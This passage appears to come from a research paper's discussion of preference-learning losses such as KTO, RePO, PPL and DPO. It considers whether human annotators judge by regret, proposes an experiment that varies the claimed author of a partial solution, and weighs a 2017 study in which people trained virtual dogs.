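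A loss can also produce better models without describing how people judge, so benchmark scores can't settle whether people judge by regret. If they could, KTO's results with the 4B model would support its theory of gains and losses over regret. RePO's success may come from the extra weight it puts on later tokens rather than from modelling regret, which is plausible in mathematics because the answer usually comes at the end. Testing DPO with the same token weights would check this explanation.

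To find out whether people take the behaviour policy into account, researchers could show annotators the same unfinished solution, telling some that a strong model wrote it and others that a weak one did. All of them would compare it with a second solution by a known author. Under the 2022 model, who wrote the first solution should make no difference as long as annotators can judge the steps themselves. Under the definition that PPL and RePO share, annotators should favour the first solution more often when they think a strong model will finish it.

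The closest existing evidence is the 2017 experiment with virtual dogs, in which participants praised a badly behaved dog more than a good dog for the same step. Under PPL's definition, people who expect the badly behaved dog to go wrong again should rate its step lower. But participants were training the dogs, not choosing the better of two clips, and may have wanted to encourage improvement.
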